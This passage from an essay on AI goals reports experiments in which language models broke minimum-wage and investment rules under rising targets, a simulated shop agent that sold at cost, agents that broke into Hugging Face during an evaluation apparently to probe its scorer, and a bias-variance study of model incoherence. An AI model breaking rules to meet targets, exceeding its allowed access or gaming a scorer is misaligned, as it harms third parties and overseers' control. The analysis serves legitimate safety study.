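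A request to break a limit also draws attention to the limit, which may explain part of the difference. But that supports the reply to Mitchell, because it means some of these models had the relevant common sense and didn't apply it. They could recognise the violation when somebody pointed to it, but committed it when they were focused only on the target.

Ling and colleagues also ran some of the jobs for 30 rounds. The model could remember earlier rounds, and the target got harder every ten rounds. In the wage-setting job, the last cost target was 2,200 yuan, which no legal wage could meet because the minimum wage was 2,320 yuan. The table shows how often each model broke the rule.

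| Model | Investment, rounds 11–20 | Investment, rounds 21–30 | Wages, rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 76.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

All eight models obeyed both rules in the first ten rounds and the wage rule in the next ten. When the target stayed at its original level, they obeyed for all 30 rounds, so the rising target must have caused the violations. A sensible employee would have missed the target and explained why. In a third job, on the online platform, rising targets made no difference to seven of the eight models, so pressure doesn't always have this effect.

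The results are good evidence against the idea that a system with plenty of common sense will automatically moderate its goal. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the models broke a rule to reach an assigned target in a simulation, and none of them had a chance to seize anything larger. The results also show no clear trend with ability. The small Qwen model had the worst overall record and GPT-5.4 the second best, but once the investment target rose, GPT-5.4 broke the limit in every decision, while Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most restrained. Developers have since released more capable models than any of these.

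Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that such failures are unavoidable. Training on human ratings combines accuracy, politeness and safety into a single score. In Sarma's view, a system trained this way can only weigh a rule against other things, never treat it as binding. The penalty of 50 clips per unit in the metal example had this weakness. But a model trained with a score doesn't necessarily optimise that score. Three models kept to the minimum wage in every run, although breaking it would have let them meet their target. Sarma could answer that these models would have broken it too under more pressure, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

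*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025) describes a cruder case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o ran a simulated online shop. Its instructions were to maximise profit through aggressive growth in sales volume. It cut the price to $50, which was also what each item cost the shop, so sales left nothing to cover the weekly overhead of $3,000 or the advertising. The shop finished the year with a loss of $99,090.

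GPT-4o could surely have explained why a shop shouldn't sell at cost. When it was told to pursue both long-term profit and customers' trust, it made about $1.34 million. With the original instruction and a program that blocked unprofitable prices, it made $658,000. The wording of the goal made a large difference, and a simple restriction prevented the disaster. However, the agent mainly harmed its own employer and failed even to make a profit, so it doesn't resemble a machine that pursues its goal brilliantly at everyone's expense. The evidence is also thin. Akarlar says in one place that the shop failed in 82.7% of weeks, or 43 of the 52, and in another that only 12 weeks ended at or below zero. Akarlar credits the paper's own, more elaborate system with better results under the same pressure, but that system was also told to protect profit and trust.

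Outside simulations, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. In August, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. One incident can't show how often agents would act like this, and an agent's motive is hard to establish from a record of what it did. But in this case, agents with considerable general ability disregarded other people's property for the sake of a very narrow goal.

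### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

Mitchell expects intelligence to make a machine wiser, while Bostrom fears it would make one better at pursuing a worthless goal. A third possibility is that intelligent machines will often fail without pursuing anything in particular. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic, proposed that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, tested the theory on language models.

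Hägele and colleagues divided a model's errors into bias and variance. Suppose one clock is always ten minutes slow, and another is ten minutes slow half the time and ten minutes fast the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The slow clock's error is all bias, because it is wrong in the same way every time. The erratic clock is right on average, so its error is all variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the slow clock and 1 for the erratic one. A machine that steadily pursued the wrong goal should make errors like the slow clock's.

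The researchers gave each model the same question at least 30 times and compared the answers. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were more incoherent, although about as many of them were correct. The pattern therefore arises not only because hard questions take longer.

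As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

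Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This is evidence against picturing today's models as flawless maximisers, but weaker evidence on whether they have goals. A chess player may lose each game through a different blunder, so that most of her error is variance, and still want to win every time. A paperclip maximiser might look equally incoherent if its task were hard for it.

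Variance can also be a large share of a system's error and still be small. A clock that is four minutes slow half the time and two minutes fast the other half has an average squared error of 10, of which 9 is variance and 1 is bias. It is far more accurate than a clock that is always ten minutes slow, but far less coherent. Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging nine independent readings of this clock would cut the variance from 9 to 1 and leave the bias unchanged, so half of the remaining error would be bias. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question. They point out that an agent usually can't do this with actions in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again. It could still compare many plans before acting on one.

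Their tasks also had clear correct answers, and they believe that training had not rewarded the models for anything else. They expect that if developers train a system toward the wrong objective, the resulting bias will dominate as the system becomes more capable, because its other errors will shrink. Econ-SafeBench used a target that conflicted with the rules, and several models failed very consistently. GPT-5.4 broke the investment limit in every decision once the target was too high to meet legally. Its failures in those rounds had no variance, so taking a vote among many copies of the model wouldn't have prevented them.
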